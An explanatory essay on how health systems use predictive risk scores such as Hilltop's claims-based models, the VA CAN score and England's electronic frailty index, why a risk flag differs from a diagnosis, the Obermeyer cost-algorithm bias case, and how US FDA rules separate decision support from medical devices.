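# Governing AI population health risk flags as decision support rather than diagnosis

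## How health systems turn patient records into risk flags

Health systems hold records on far more people than their staff can phone or examine in a month, so many run software over all their patients' records to choose whom to contact first. The software gives each person a risk score, usually an estimated probability that a particular event, such as an emergency admission, will happen within a set period. Someone picks a threshold, and everyone who scores above it gets a risk flag, a notice to staff that the person may need attention. Most people flagged this way have not asked for help, and some have not seen a doctor for months.

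Population flags differ from two other kinds of medical software, bedside alarms and tools that read scans. A bedside alarm monitors a patient who is already in a hospital bed and has a nurse responsible for them. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice With Decubitus Risk Prediction Alerts* (2026) describes a hospital pilot in which software updated every inpatient's risk of pressure sores daily for eight weeks. The software marked 128 of 428 admissions as at risk at least once, and nurses wrote a care plan for 101 of them. A tool that reads scans works on an image that a clinician ordered because of a question about one patient. A population flag is raised for someone who is not in a hospital bed, often before any clinician has a question about them.

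### From claims to a score

Maryland's version is unusually well documented. The Hilltop Institute, a research group at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, scores state residents on Medicare (federal insurance, mainly for people over 65) and Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes). *Risk Score Specifications and Codebook for The Hilltop Institute's Pre- Models* (Goetschius, Barefoot and colleagues, 2026) reports that by January 2026 the scores covered about 350,000 Medicare patients in a state primary care program, 1.4 million people in Medicaid managed care and about 390,000 others. One score, Pre-AH, estimates a patient's risk of a hospital admission or emergency visit for any of ten conditions that good primary care can often manage without hospital treatment.

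Hilltop works mostly from insurance claims. Each month it receives new claims from hospitals, physicians and pharmacies, with codes for diagnoses, procedures and drugs. Its analysts turn the codes into about 200 risk factors. Some are yes-or-no entries, such as whether the claims history shows heart failure, and others are counts, such as the number of admissions over the past 12 months. Hilltop also uses age, race and neighborhood figures like the local poverty rate, which stand in for personal circumstances that claims don't record. Other health systems have richer data. The Veterans Health Administration, which runs health care for US military veterans, includes laboratory results and vital signs from the medical record in its own score.

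To train the model, Hilltop's analysts cut three years of claims into months and relate each person's risk factors in one month to what happened to that person in the next. The model has this form:

log [ p / (1 − p) ] = φ(t) + βX + ΩV

Here p is the probability of the event next month. X holds facts that change over time, such as diagnoses and recent admissions, and V holds facts that don't. The term φ(t) adjusts for how long the person has been in the data. The analysts train the model by finding the weights β and Ω that best fit 80 percent of the past data, then check it on the other 20 percent. They refit it every quarter, and each month they apply the latest weights to everyone's latest records.

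Goetschius and colleagues give a simplified example with three invented weights: 0.1 for asthma, 0.02 for each year of age, and −0.00001 for each dollar of median income in the patient's ZIP code. A 66-year-old with asthma, in a ZIP code where the median income is $55,000, gets 0.1 + 1.32 − 0.55 = 0.87, which converts to a probability of about 70 percent. Most real scores are far lower. If the same patient joined Medicare a few months ago and the claims do not yet show the asthma, the probability drops to about 68 percent, even though the patient is no healthier.

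Hilltop handles incomplete data by fitting four versions of each model, for people with more or less complete records. This helps, but a patient's score can move without any change in health when their claims history reaches 12 months and the analysts switch them to a fuller version. Scores also move when a new diagnosis appears, and when a quarterly refit changes the weight on an old one. A care manager who sees a jump can't tell from the score alone which of these has happened.

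### From a score to a list

Primary care practices and Medicaid plans receive scores for their own patients only, ranked from highest to lowest. Hilltop gives the example of an imaginary practice with 130 patients, ranked in thirteen groups of ten. The top group has a 75 percent risk of an avoidable hospital event, the next 15 percent and the third 5 percent. Seven of the thirteen groups are below 1 percent. If the practice has time to follow twenty people closely, it would start with the top two groups. The rationale is that patients at highest risk are likely to gain most from extra care, a plausible assumption that a ranking by risk does not test.

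Staff see each score with "reasons for risk", the main risk factors behind it that someone could act on. The Hilltop Institute's *Prediction Tools Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) warns users that these factors are not necessarily causes. For example, a recent emergency room visit may raise a patient's score because people who go to the emergency room tend to go again, not because the visit made them ill.

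Hilltop wants its users to rank patients rather than sort them into "high" and "low" risk. But anyone with limited hours has to stop somewhere on the list, and other health systems set that point in advance. One example is the Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score for veterans. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that runs every week on more than five million veterans and estimates each one's chance of hospitalization or death within 90 days. The software converts these probabilities into percentile ranks from 0 to 99, and several Veterans Affairs operations use the 90th percentile as the threshold. But *Risk of Hospital Readmissions and Association With Receipt of Post‐Hospitalization Care Coordination* (2025), which uses a one-year form of the score, counts veterans as high risk from the 85th percentile,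 a difference that would add about 250,000 people on a list of five million.

Different thresholds can be valid because a threshold is a choice, which often depends on how many flagged patients the staff can handle. The managers of an English hospital pilot acknowledged this. They bought a model that predicts which patients will miss an outpatient appointment and gives each patient a score between 0 and 1. Laverty, McCawley and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of how a predictive model pilot intervention addresses patient non-attendance*, report that the cut-offs between the low, medium and high bands came from a review of early results, partly so that staff would see an appropriate number of high-risk patients.

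### Who receives the list

What happens next depends on whose screen the list appears on. Rules differ by country, state and employer, but in the United States the usual division of labor is roughly this:

| Who | What they can decide about a flagged patient | What they have to leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | Whether the patient has the condition, which tests to order, what to prescribe | Whether the insurer will pay |
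| Nurse | How to assess the patient, what goes into the nursing care plan | Diagnosis and prescribing, except where a license allows them (as for many nurse practitioners) |
| Care manager, often a nurse or social worker | Whom to call first, which programs and services to offer | Signs that the patient is getting worse, which go to a clinician |
| Pharmacist | Whether the recorded drugs clash or have run out, what to advise | Most changes to a prescription |
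| Scheduler or clerk | When to send a reminder, which slot to offer | Every clinical question |
| Insurer's reviewer | Whether a request for payment meets the plan's terms | Diagnosis and treatment |

Hilltop does not tell practices what to do for a high-risk patient. Goetschius and colleagues mention checking the patient's medications, patient education and help with scheduling, and add that the scores should not override their users' expertise. The scores are decision support, meaning software output that informs a person who makes the decision and can reach a different one. The next step was smaller in the English pilot, where clerks and medical secretaries phoned patients, asked whether they were coming, and offered transport or an interpreter if that would help.

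Often nobody takes the next step. Across the nine outpatient services in the first phase of that pilot, staff phoned between 3 and 39 percent of the patients they could have called. Lists can also be out of date. Uzma Jilani, who leads data strategy at a company that sells population health services, complains that care managers get worklists full of apparent gaps in care that they have to check. *How AI could move care management beyond reacting to gaps* (Jilani, 2026) describes a hypothetical patient who gets repeated calls about a diabetes assessment she has already completed, because the result never reached the reporting system.

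### Surfacing, diagnosing, treating and paying

Suppose a health system uses software to score its patients' risk of heart failure, and the software flags a retired bus driver. At this point, the software has surfaced the driver's name to a member of staff because the driver's records resemble those of people who later fell ill, but nobody has examined the driver.

A diagnosis is a clinician's conclusion, after assessing a particular patient, that the patient has a particular condition. The clinician asks the driver about breathlessness and swollen ankles, listens to the heart, orders tests, and may well decide that the driver does not have heart failure. Treatment is a further decision. A drug has side effects and the driver may not want it, so two patients with the same diagnosis can reasonably leave with different prescriptions. An insurer or public payer separately decides whether to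 pay for the scan or the drug, based on the terms of the plan as well as medical considerations, and usually without the decision-maker ever meeting the driver.

A risk flag does only the first of these four jobs. They are easy to confuse in practice because different people can do all four while looking at the same number.

A reader could mistake Hilltop's diabetes score for a diagnosis. The score estimates the risk of hospital care for severe complications of type 2 diabetes. The Hilltop Institute gives one to everyone in the covered groups, with or without a diabetes diagnosis on record, to avoid missing people with undiagnosed diabetes. But some of the complications the model counts, such as gas gangrene, also occur in people who do not have diabetes. A high score may therefore belong to someone with undiagnosed diabetes or to someone without diabetes, and only an assessment can determine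 which.

### Two ways to lean too hard on a flag

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automated output. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds, one of which is the error of commission, where someone follows wrong advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) adds the condition that the clinician already has information that contradicts the advice. In the case of Jilani's patient, a care manager would make an error of commission by booking a second assessment because the worklist shows a gap, even though the completed assessment is open in the chart.

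An error of omission is a failure to act because the software raised no flag. Limongi (2026), in *Deciding with the machine*, gives the example of a new nurse who notices that a patient is getting slightly worse but puts off telling anyone because "the system did not flag anything". *MDEF-AI* (2026), a framework for evaluating clinical software, adds that a low score can have the same effect, since staff may take it as active reassurance.

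Missing unflagged patients who need care deserves at least as much attention as acting on wrong flags, because so many patients are unflagged. With a threshold at the 90th percentile, nine patients in ten have no flag. In the most recent year that Kolla and colleagues studied, about half of the veterans who were hospitalized or died within 90 days had scored below that threshold.

### How common the flags are

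In 2025, 59 percent of US hospitals used AI to identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). The paper analyzed survey answers from 2,203 hospitals, weighted to represent the country. The survey form gives readmission risk as its example, so this category is close to population flagging but not identical. Separate questions covered risk prediction for inpatients (70 percent), help with reading medical images (55 percent) and scheduling, which includes predicting no-shows (53 percent). A "yes" answer does not show how many patients a hospital scores or whether anyone follows up with the patients it flags.

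Based on a 2025 brief from ONC, the federal office for health information technology, about 62 percent of all hospitals used predictive AI to flag high-risk outpatients in 2024. The brief's own figure is 87 percent, up from 78 percent the year before, because it counts only hospitals that used predictive AI, which were 71 percent of the total. The questions changed somewhat between the two surveys, so the small difference between 62 and 59 percent probably means little.

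Insurers use similar software. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) summarizes a 2025 survey of 93 insurers by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings together state insurance regulators. It found that 84 percent used AI or machine learning in some part of their business. Among those selling individual major medical plans, 61 percent were using or exploring it for disease management, and 68 percent for prior authorization, in which an insurer approves care before it happens. These two figures include insurers that were only exploring the technology. NAIC's *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025) lists only 29 percent as in production for prior authorization, compared with 70 percent for the management of utilization, severity and quality.

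Published accounts of public health staff using AI are much scarcer. Harrison (2026), in the scoping review *The Current Roles of AI in Public Health Practice*, looked for reports from January 2020 to July 2025 on AI that public health professionals were using in settings relevant to high-income countries, excluding disease outbreaks. Of the 5,400 records found, eight qualified. Three were about chatbots, two about symptom checkers, two about summarizing research evidence, and one about forecasting demand for services. None described a risk flag run over patient records, and most did not robustly evaluate whether the tool worked. This is partly because of where the review looked, since studies of hospital and veterans' risk scores belong to a different literature. Still, a county health department considering buying a risk-flag tool would find almost nothing published by its peers.

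## What a risk flag says and what a diagnosis says

A risk score is a frequency observed in other people and applied to one person. If the heart-failure software gives the retired bus driver a score of 12 percent, this means that of every 100 people with similar records, about 12 had an unplanned admission for heart failure within a year. The score estimates P(Y = 1 | X = x), where Y is 1 if a person has such an admission and 0 if not, and x is what the person's records contain. The flag means only that the score is above a threshold somebody chose.

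A diagnosis is a conclusion about the driver alone, which a clinician draws from a history, an examination and tests. A later heart scan may show that it was wrong. A year without a hospital stay wouldn't show that the driver's score of 12 percent was wrong, because 88 of the 100 similar people stayed out of the hospital too. Only the outcomes of many patients can show whether the scores were accurate.

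The score also differs from a diagnosis because it estimates the chance of an admission in the coming year, not whether the driver has heart failure today. Many people with well-treated heart failure go a year without an admission, and some people first learn they have it in an emergency room. Even a score of 90 percent would therefore not directly estimate the chance that the driver has heart failure.

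### Counting hits and misses

Suppose the health system runs this software on 100,000 adults, of whom 1,000 will have an unplanned heart-failure admission within a year. The software flags 2,000 people, and 300 of them go on to have such an admission within the year.

| | Admission within a year | No admission | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 1,700 | 2,000 |
| Not flagged | 700 | 97,300 | 98,000 |
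| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the event, here 300 / 2,000 = 15 percent. Sensitivity is the share of people with the event whom the software flagged, here 300 / 1,000 = 30 percent. These two are easy to confuse because the same 300 people are the numerator in both. Specificity is the share of people without the event whom the software left unflagged, here 97,300 / 99,000, or about 98 percent.

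At a positive predictive value of 15 percent, a flagged person is 15 times as likely to have an admission as the average adult in this population, whose risk is 1 percent. That is a decent reason to phone the flagged people first, but it doesn't justify writing "heart failure" in anyone's chart, because 1,700 of the 2,000 people flagged will have no such admission.

Reading "not flagged" as a finding is no safer. The unflagged group contains 700 of the coming admissions, more than twice as many as the flagged group. Each unflagged person's risk is low, at about 0.7 percent, but it was only 1 percent before the software ran. If an unflagged patient comes in breathless with swollen ankles, the missing flag is very weak evidence against heart failure, and the symptoms should count for far more.

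Positive predictive value also depends on how common the event is. The relationship is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Here prevalence is the share of the population with the event. If the health system ran the same software on a younger population with 500 admissions per 100,000 instead of 1,000, positive predictive value would fall from 15 to about 8 percent. At a heart clinic with 10,000 admissions per 100,000 patients, it would rise to about 66 percent. These figures are based on unchanged sensitivity and specificity, which is optimistic because both often shift in a new population. The predictive value a vendor reports from one hospital may therefore be a poor guide to the value at another.

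### Calibration

A score is calibrated if its estimated probabilities match how often the event happens. Of the people with a score near 12 percent, about 12 percent should have an admission, and the same should hold at 2 percent and at 40 percent. Unlike positive predictive value, calibration doesn't depend on the threshold.

A calibrated score can still be useless for deciding whom to phone. A model that gave all 100,000 adults a score of 1 percent would be right on average, but it would lack discrimination, which is how well a score ranks people who will have the event above people who won't. Researchers often measure discrimination with the c-statistic, the chance that a randomly chosen person with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. The c-statistic is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

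Even a well-calibrated score describes people with records like the driver's, not the driver individually. The 100 similar people are similar only in what their records contain. Some of them are breathless today, and others walked three miles this morning. If the records included that information, the software would split them into groups with different scores, and both the old and the new scores could be well calibrated. The Hilltop Institute's patient whose asthma had not yet appeared in the claims is an example of such missing information.

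### Moving the threshold

The health system could flag more or fewer people. The table adds two invented alternatives to the worked example, using the same scores for the same 100,000 adults.

| People flagged | Admissions caught | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity | Flagged, no admission | Admissions among the unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 125 | 25% | 12.5% | 375 | 875 |
| 2,000 | 300 | 15% | 30% | 1,700 | 700 |
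| 10,000 | 600 | 6% | 60% | 9,400 | 400 |

Lowering the threshold catches more admissions but also flags many more people who won't be admitted. Catching more admissions while flagging fewer of these people requires a better score. The right threshold depends on what follows a flag. If the calls are short, 9,400 unneeded phone calls may be tolerable, but the same number of unneeded heart scans would overwhelm most clinics.

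With a score of 12 percent, the driver is flagged when the health system flags 2,000 people but not when it flags only 500. The driver's heart, records and score are the same in both cases. A manager could remove the flag because two nurses had left, so it is hard to read the flag as a medical finding.

### England's electronic frailty index

Frailty is a loss of bodily reserves that leaves a person, usually an older one, vulnerable to serious harm from a fairly minor illness. General practices in England, for example, can't examine every patient over 65 for it, so many have used the electronic frailty index (eFI), which uses the records they already hold.

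In *Development and validation of an electronic frailty index* (2016), Clegg, Bates and colleagues grouped about 2,200 record codes into 36 "deficits", such as heart failure, dizziness, falls and being housebound. A patient's score is the number of deficits they have divided by 36. To set the categories, the team divided the range from 0 to 0.49, the score that only 1 percent of patients exceeded, into four equal bands. Patients up to 0.12 are "fit", those up to 0.24 have mild frailty, those up to 0.36 moderate, and those above 0.36 severe. The cut-points therefore come from the spread of scores, and nobody examined patients to set them.

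A hypothetical 70-year-old woman has high blood pressure, diabetes, arthritis, thyroid disease, hearing loss, poor eyesight, an old stomach ulcer, trouble sleeping and five regular prescriptions. These nine deficits give her a score of 0.25, which is in the moderate band. She may also swim every morning, but the index cannot lower her score to reflect that.

The index works well for groups. Clegg and colleagues built it on the records of 200,000 people and tested it on those of more than 700,000 others aged 65 to 95. People in the severe band died within a year at about 4.5 times the rate of "fit" people, after adjustment for age and sex. Their rate of unplanned hospital admission was about five times as high. The c-statistic for death within a year was 0.72 in one set of records and 0.76 in the other.

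Predictions for individuals are much weaker. *Evaluating frailty scores to predict mortality in older adults* (Stow, Matthews and colleagues, 2018) compared the eFI scores of 13,149 people aged 75 and over who died in 2015, taken three months before death, with those of the same number of survivors matched by age and sex. Identifying about three-quarters of the deaths required a threshold of 0.19, in the middle of the mild band. In a validation sample weighted to resemble the population, this threshold flagged about half of the people, and only 11 percent of those flagged died. At the threshold for severe frailty, sensitivity fell to 23 percent and specificity rose from 53 to 91 percent. With the same death rate, that gives a positive predictive value of about 16 percent, so even the severe band predicts individual deaths poorly.

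A fairer test of whether the index identifies frailty, rather than predicts death, is to compare it with a clinical assessment. Surprisingly little evidence of this kind exists for a tool in national use. Brack, Kynn and colleagues (2023), in *Validated frailty measures using electronic primary care records*, reviewed studies that checked record-based measures against an in-person assessment, and found only one study of the eFI that met their criteria. It covered 60 patients in Australia. The assessors counted a patient as frail if at least three of five signs were present: weight loss, weakness, exhaustion, slow walking and low activity. The eFI had a sensitivity of 84 percent, a specificity of 78 percent and a positive predictive value of 52 percent. With so few patients, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 98 percent.

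Brack and colleagues then applied these rates to an imaginary British practice with 10,000 patients, about 1,800 of them over 65. The eFI would flag 597 people, of whom 272 would be frail and 325 would not. It would miss another 51 frail patients.

A larger English study, *The Convergent Validity of the electronic Frailty Index (eFI)* (Broad, Carter and colleagues, 2020), had less favorable results. Community nurses visited 265 of their patients at home and, without knowing their eFI scores, rated them on the Clinical Frailty Scale, a nine-point scale based on clinical judgment. The index flagged 242 patients as moderately or severely frail, and the nurses agreed about 166 of them, or 69 percent. But the nurses rated 68 percent of all the patients as moderately or severely frail, so a flagged patient was barely more likely to be frail than the average patient in the study. The nurses also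 rated 14 of the 23 unflagged patients as frail, so assuming that an unflagged patient was not frail would have been wrong in most cases.

These patients were older and frailer than over-65s in general, and Broad and colleagues note that studies of younger, fitter people found better agreement. They suggest that the overestimates occur because a deficit can stay on the record after the problem has gone away. I would not use their figures to predict how the index performs across a whole practice, but they illustrate how much the meaning of a flag depends on who is in the population.

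### When practices turned the index into diagnoses

Since 2017, the national contract has required English general practices to identify patients aged 65 and over with moderate or severe frailty. NHS England's Q&A for practices, *Electronic Frailty Index*, says that patients with severe frailty should get a yearly medication review and, if clinically appropriate, an assessment of their risk of falls. For patients with moderate frailty, practices need only consider these steps. Practices may use the electronic frailty index to draw up the list, but a clinician must confirm each diagnosis.

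The guidance gives expected rates of about 3 percent for severe frailty and about 12 percent for moderate frailty among over-65s. The same shares fell into the top two bands when Clegg and colleagues set the index's cut-points. These rates reflect where the cut-points lie, so a practice that finds severe frailty in exactly 3 percent of its over-65s has not shown that its diagnoses are right.

Some practices used their record software to convert eFI results directly into diagnosis codes for whole lists of patients at once, without involving a clinician. This is known as batch-coding. NHS England's *GMS Contract requirements for the identification and management of people with frailty* (2017) advised against it. The statement describes the eFI as a tool for sorting populations by risk, which "cannot on its own make a diagnosis of frailty". It warns that wrongly diagnosed patients may receive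 unsuitable treatment or have future care planned around a condition they don't have. It adds that batch-coding does not meet the contract, which requires clinical judgment.

In Brack and colleagues' hypothetical practice, batch-coding everyone above the study's threshold would have given 325 people a false diagnosis. A code also lasts longer than a flag, and more people see it. Practices are supposed to promote a fuller version of the summary record, which other NHS services can read and which includes whether a patient has frailty. A hospital doctor who opens it may see a diagnosis with no indication that it was made without examining the patient.

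NHS England gave practices two ways to clean up the codes afterwards. They could delete the codes in bulk and start again with clinical judgment, or review everyone coded as severely frail and remove the code from those who weren't. The British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, similarly tells practices in *Identification and management of patients with frailty* to treat such tools "as guides only" and let an experienced clinician decide whether to apply the code.

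Best, Shuweihdi and colleagues (2025) present an improved version of the index, eFI2, in *Development and external validation of the electronic frailty index 2*. It predicts whether a person will start a home care package, enter a care home, go to the hospital with a fall or fracture, or die within one year. They developed it on 78,760 people in Bradford and tested it on 660,417 in Wales. The C-index, a form of the c-statistic for outcomes over time, was 0.80 in Bradford and 0.72 in Wales. The calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks vary as much as the actual ones, was 1.00 in Bradford and 1.10 in Wales, so the actual risks in Wales were somewhat more spread out than the predictions.

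Unlike the original index, eFI2 gives some deficits more weight than others and allows for problems that go away. It also has new cut-points: mild frailty starts at 0.09, moderate at 0.16 and severe at 0.24 (Nimmons, Clegg and Walters, 2025, *Using the new electronic frailty index (eFI2) to aid frailty identification*). A score of 0.25 is therefore moderate on the old index and severe on the new one, and practices whose software suppliers are replacing one with the other could easily misread it. eFI2 predicts better than the original, but Nimmons and colleagues write that the developers meant neither version as a diagnostic tool, and that a clinical assessment should follow the score. They also urge caution before adding the word "frailty" to records that patients can read, because many people dislike the label and it may discourage them from looking after themselves.

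### A cost prediction read as a measure of need

The eFI that practices batch-coded was at least designed to find frailty. Staff can also make a different mistake, misreading what a score predicts. The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for care management, a program that gives people with complex needs extra help from nurses and more primary care appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

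The hospital automatically identified patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile for enrollment in the program. For those above the 55th percentile, it sent the primary care physician some background on the patient and asked the physician to consider the program. The same score therefore worked almost as a decision at the top of the range and as a prompt lower down. Not everyone above the higher threshold enrolled, since 3 percent of the sample was above it and only 1.3 percent of the sample enrolled.

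The algorithm's stated goal was to predict complex health needs, but it predicted each patient's total medical costs in the following year. Sicker people usually have higher costs, but Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anemia.

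The score was calibrated on cost for both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and costs were also close in the top 5 percent. But Black patients had costs that were $1,801 lower per year on average than those of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transportation, work and child care, and to discrimination and distrust between patients and the health system. A model that correctly predicts lower spending for a group that gets less care will rank its members too low on need, even if race is left out of the inputs, as it was here.

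To estimate the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients above it rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This result, the study's most quoted, overstates what a better model could do because the simulation used patients' actual conditions in the year being predicted, which are unknown at the time of scoring.

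As a more practical test, Obermeyer and colleagues changed the predicted outcome, training three new models in the same way on the same kind of data. When the model predicted total cost, 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group were Black. The share was 21.0 percent when it predicted avoidable costs, from emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7 percent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was modestly worse at identifying high-cost patients, with its highest-risk group accounting for 12.1 percent of all costs, against 16.5 percent for the cost model. The algorithm's manufacturer then repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Working with the researchers, it tried predicting a combination of health and cost, which cut the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score by 84 percent.

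The hospital asked physicians for their judgment, but they corrected the ranking only slightly, if at all. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled. If the hospital had enrolled people at random within each risk level, at the same rates, the figure would have been 18.3 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level would have given 26.9 percent. Enrollment also depended on eligibility rules and patients' choices, so this is not a clean test of the physicians. It is still a reason not to assume that a human in the process will notice what a score leaves out.

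The hypothetical heart-failure score could mislead in the same way because it predicts admissions. A patient who lives two hours from a hospital, or fears the bill, may stay home despite being just as ill as a patient who is admitted. A well-calibrated score would rank the patient who stays home lower, and a care manager who reads it as a measure of sickness would call that patient after the other.

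### Aren't diagnoses probabilities too?

A skeptic can fairly reply that clinicians also deal in probabilities. Scans and blood tests produce false positives. High blood pressure is defined by a threshold on a continuous scale, much as a flag is. Some conditions, including frailty, have no definitive test. Broad and colleagues note that experts have not agreed on a definition of frailty, and researchers have checked the eFI against quite different clinical standards. If a cardiologist and a software tool both put the probability that the bus driver has heart failure at 80 percent, why should only the cardiologist's estimate count as a diagnosis?

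I think much of this is right. We can't distinguish diagnoses from flags simply by saying that diagnoses are certain and flags are not. Timing doesn't distinguish them either, because some flags, including the eFI, are about conditions people may already have.

The cardiologist and the software still reach their conclusions differently. The cardiologist reached 80 percent by choosing questions and tests for this driver, and can order another test if the answers don't fit together. The software uses whatever the records contain. If they show no heart scan, the driver may never have had symptoms, or may have had them for months and told nobody, and a clinician can find out which by asking.

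Someone also has to take responsibility for a diagnosis. The cardiologist decides whether 80 percent is enough to act on, explains this to the driver, and revises the diagnosis if the next scan disagrees. When a name appears on a worklist, nobody has done any of this yet. (Whether the law treats the software as a medical device is a separate question.)

Greater accuracy would narrow the gap between a flag and a diagnosis but not close it. If a score for existing heart failure had a positive predictive value of 95 percent, a clinician might reasonably confirm most cases with a short visit and a single test. But one flagged patient in twenty would still not have the condition, and the clinician could not tell which one from the score alone. A medical license doesn't close the gap by itself either. If a doctor copies the score into the chart as a diagnosis without assessing the patient, the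 entry has no more clinical support than one added by batch-coding.

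## Where the law separates decision support from a medical device

In US law, whether a risk flag counts as a medical device depends mostly on how its maker intends it to be used. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device, roughly, as a product intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, which can include software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, can find evidence of that intent in a product's labeling, advertising and sales claims, as the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims (2026) points out. A vendor could therefore sell the same heart-failure model to a hospital's planning office and to its nurses, and the law could treat the two products differently.

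If software counts as a medical device, its maker often has to submit evidence about it to FDA before selling it, and has to report deaths and serious injuries afterwards. Device law imposes neither requirement on a company whose software falls outside the definition.

In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act added section 520(o)(1), which removes five kinds of software function from the device definition. The two that matter for risk flags are exclusion (A), for administrative support, and exclusion (E), for some clinical decision support. Both apply to functions rather than whole products, so if one program prints a planning report and sounds an alarm, FDA judges the two separately. FDA can bring an excluded function back under device law if it finds, after notice and public comment, that the function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

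### "Population health management"

Exclusion (A) covers software intended "for administrative support of a health care facility". FDA's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024) reprints the full clause, whose examples include appointment schedules, information about patient populations, "analysis of historical claims data to predict future utilization or cost-effectiveness", and "population health management".

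Device law may still apply to some population flags, even though the wording above seems to exclude them. The Hilltop Institute's avoidable-hospital score, for instance, fits that wording very closely because it uses past claims to predict future hospital use, and primary care practices use it to manage their populations.

The opening words limit the list to examples of administrative support, but a nurse who uses a score to decide whose breathing to ask about is doing clinical work. Congress also wrote exclusion (E) for software that informs clinical decisions, and attached four conditions to it. If "population health management" covered any software run on a whole population, a vendor could avoid those conditions by scoring 100,000 patients at once instead of one at a time.

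FDA has not said which reading it accepts. Its *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019), still the agency's policy on this exclusion, quotes the clause without defining "population health management" and adds only that FDA had not historically considered most of the listed functions to be devices. FDA's *Digital Health Policy Navigator*, an online questionnaire for software makers, repeats the clause and leaves vendors to decide whether their software is for administrative support. Those who answer yes get the result "likely not a device".

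The passage on laboratory systems suggests that FDA doesn't treat every flag in an administrative product as administrative. Software that manages a laboratory's work is outside the definition of a device, but a function that analyzes data from a medical device and flags an out-of-range result is still a device.

### Four conditions for decision support

Software qualifies for exclusion (E) only if it meets all four of these criteria:

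1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from a system that takes measurements from the body.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
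4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when making a diagnosis or treatment decision about an individual patient.

In the statute's first criterion, "signal" means a raw measurement, not a warning that a patient may be at risk, which is how people in population health often use the word. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance on exclusion (E), gives the electrical activity that an electrocardiogram (ECG) picks up as an example. A "pattern" is a series of such measurements. A single laboratory glucose result is medical information and satisfies the second criterion, but the readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern and fail the first. Blood pressures taken at separate clinic visits generally aren't a pattern.

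FDA acknowledges a continuum between a single reading and a continuous stream. Its examples treat hourly pulse and oxygen readings as a pattern. But in an example with daily readings from a wearable product, the agency finds only criteria 3 and 4 unmet, which implies that daily readings can meet the first two.

If the heart-failure score uses diagnoses, prescriptions, laboratory results and blood pressures from clinic visits, it passes criterion 1 and probably criterion 2. It would fail both if the vendor added ECG traces. Neighborhood figures like the ones Hilltop uses are harder to classify. FDA wants a patient's medical information to relate to clinical care, with "well-understood and accepted sources" supporting its relevance. Many published studies link poverty to hospital admissions, but few clinicians would call a neighborhood's poverty rate medical information about the bus driver.

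### From the 2022 guidance to the 2026 guidance

In its September 2022 guidance, FDA read criterion 3 to cover software that offers a clinician information and options, but not software that gives a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output. According to the National Law Review's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Technology*, a risk probability or risk score for a specific disease or condition counted as a specific output, so the software failed criterion 3 and was a device. FDA's one-page graphic on the guidance also listed "risk scores for disease or condition" among the outputs that make software a device. Under that reading, exclusion (E) could not cover the heart-failure score, however well the vendor explained it.

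FDA replaced this guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued the new version on January 29 to remove two leftover references to time-critical decisions. The statute and its four criteria did not change. The main addition was a policy of enforcement discretion, under which FDA could enforce device requirements but does not intend to. The policy applies if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets all the criteria.

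FDA's first example closely resembles the heart-failure score. The software predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. A health care professional then considers the result. FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for this software. It does intend to enforce them if the software also uses genetic data with no established relevance to the recommendation, or if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours.

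FDA's position is that a risk score can still be a device. Slides from a March 2026 public briefing on the guidance (Faruq and Deoras, 2026, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*) label the cardiovascular example as meeting every criterion except the third. When asked whether a single risk score is a non-device or a device under enforcement discretion, FDA official Aneesh Deoras answered that FDA intends to exercise discretion if the score meets the other criteria and if "providing a single risk score is clinically appropriate" (FDA, 2026, transcript of *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*).

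FDA still holds its 2022 view that a risk score fails criterion 3, but it has stopped enforcing it. A vendor that tells hospitals "FDA says this isn't a device" is overstating its position. FDA could also reverse the policy by revising a guidance document, without a vote in Congress.

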